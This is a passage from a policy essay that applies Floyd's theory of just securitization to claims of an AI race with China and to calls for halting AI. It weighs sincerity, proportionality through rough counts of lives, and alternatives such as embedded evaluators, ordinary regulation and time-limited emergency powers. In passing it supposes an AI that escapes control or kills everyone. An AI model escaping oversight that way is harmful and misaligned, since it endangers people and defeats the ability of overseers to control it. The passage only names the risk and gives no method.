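Individual people always qualify for protection under Floyd's second criterion, so a claim to protect all of humanity easily meets it. Hobson and Corry worry about who speaks for humanity, but that concern is about the measures that would follow. A nation qualifies if its institutions meet people's basic needs and respect the basic needs of foreigners. "American dominance" is harder to defend as a referent object, since a country can lose dominance and still meet its people's needs.

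The third criterion is sincerity, and some promoters of each claim have other motives. Bessent's remarks appeared to be aimed partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. The AI Now Institute finds that industry and national security groups increasingly cite the race as a reason to oppose regulation of large technology companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the commercial race he wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze every company in its current position would benefit Anthropic.

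People who warn about China or AI can be sincere even if their motives are mixed, and many probably are. The clearest failure is using an emergency power against a critic, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic.

Under Floyd's fourth criterion, only the good named in the just reason counts, so officials who claim to be saving the country cannot add economic growth or new medicines to the benefits of racing. Floyd does not limit the harms in this way.

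A rough count of lives shows how demanding proportionality is. If racing adds five percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone, the expected loss is about 410 million of the 8.2 billion people alive, more than the population of the United States. Counting only lives, such a race would be disproportionate even if it were certain to save every American from death. If racing raised the chance of avoiding defeat by only 30 percentage points, as in the earlier example, a little over one percentage point of added risk would be too much.

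Someone who fears a permanent worldwide dictatorship could reject this count, because such a regime would threaten far more people than the American population. Floyd also thinks governments may protect the essential character of a political order as well as lives. But officials would have to show that defeat would lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

Halting AI also does harm. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even if each year of delay caused 40 million deaths, which is a generous assumption, a one-year halt would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. A ban lasting decades would be justified only by a much larger reduction.

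### Would emergency measures work?

Rushing AI development looks like a poor way to protect the country if the country's real advantage is computing power. Securing the laboratories and limiting chip sales would protect that advantage with much less danger of catastrophe. A faster programme might even help China, since its spies could steal the better models.

A crash programme could be justified if the United States found a specific weakness, such as being unable to stop Chinese cyberattacks. The programme would then need to build defences, which does not obviously require skipping alignment tests on the most powerful models.

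If the claim is that AI threatens all of humanity, whether emergency treatment is justified depends on the size of the measure. One government could probably make one company stop one system, but a lasting worldwide ban is much less likely to work. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They see more promise in joint safety research, which could help whoever builds superintelligence first.

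The criminologist Ian Loader, who reviewed the theory alongside Floyd's summary of it, doubts that officials would apply such tests at the right time. They often deny that they are securitizing anything, so they can say the tests do not apply to them. It is also hard to reason carefully about morality in an emergency. These are good reasons to settle the rules beforehand and to rely on less drastic methods where they work.

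### Three alternatives

One alternative is risk-based management, in which companies and agencies keep testing models and reporting incidents without anyone declaring an emergency. Amodei's embedded evaluators fit this approach, and he compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Officials could adjust the rules as they learned more about the danger.

Relying on evaluators would work badly against a fast-moving threat. If AI systems improved themselves within weeks, evaluators might always be describing the previous version. Evaluators who can only report a problem also cannot stop it. If the threat were a sudden Chinese advance, testing would reduce the American lead, though perhaps not by much. Parrack notes that OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not slow the United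 States down at all.

Ordinary regulation would return more of the decision to legislatures and courts, as Wæver preferred. Opponents could challenge a rule, or its repeal, in public. The main drawback is delay. ChatGPT appeared after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and before the law entered into force in August 2024.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He says that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a rival's breakthrough or an escaped system were months away, a new statute would come too late. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by writing a law early that specifies which test results would trigger stricter controls.

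A government could also keep emergency powers but restrict them with time limits, outside review and published estimates of the risk. In Floyd's theory, emergency measures should address only the threat that justified them and cause as little harm as possible, and officials must end them once the threat is gone. She also wants officials to announce the end publicly where they can. Hegseth described the military AI race as lasting for the foreseeable future, so a waiver based on it would have no natural end.

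A time limit on emergency powers works only if renewing them requires a vote by someone outside the executive. The American National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president renew an emergency every year, and for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. An AI emergency could instead expire after 90 days unless Congress extended it.

Floyd's theory does not make an audience's consent a separate requirement, so her criteria could justify a secret waiver that nobody outside the government had agreed to. Outside review would fill this gap. Reviewers with security clearances could check the claimed threat, and officials could publish their estimate of the risk with and without the measure while keeping the technical details secret. The public would then know whether the government had accepted a danger or never examined it.

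These restrictions would have drawbacks in a real emergency. A rival could wait for the powers to expire, or learn from the estimates what worried American officials. Congress might not agree in time to extend a useful measure. Review could take days that the government did not have, though it could issue an urgent order first and have it reviewed immediately afterward.

The harm from a mistake also depends on what the emergency power allows. A government can restart a harmless system a week after halting it, but if it waives a test, it may release a system that nobody can recall. The effects of a brief halt could be just as hard to reverse if it gave China a decisive lead, but the American advantage in computing power makes that unlikely for now.
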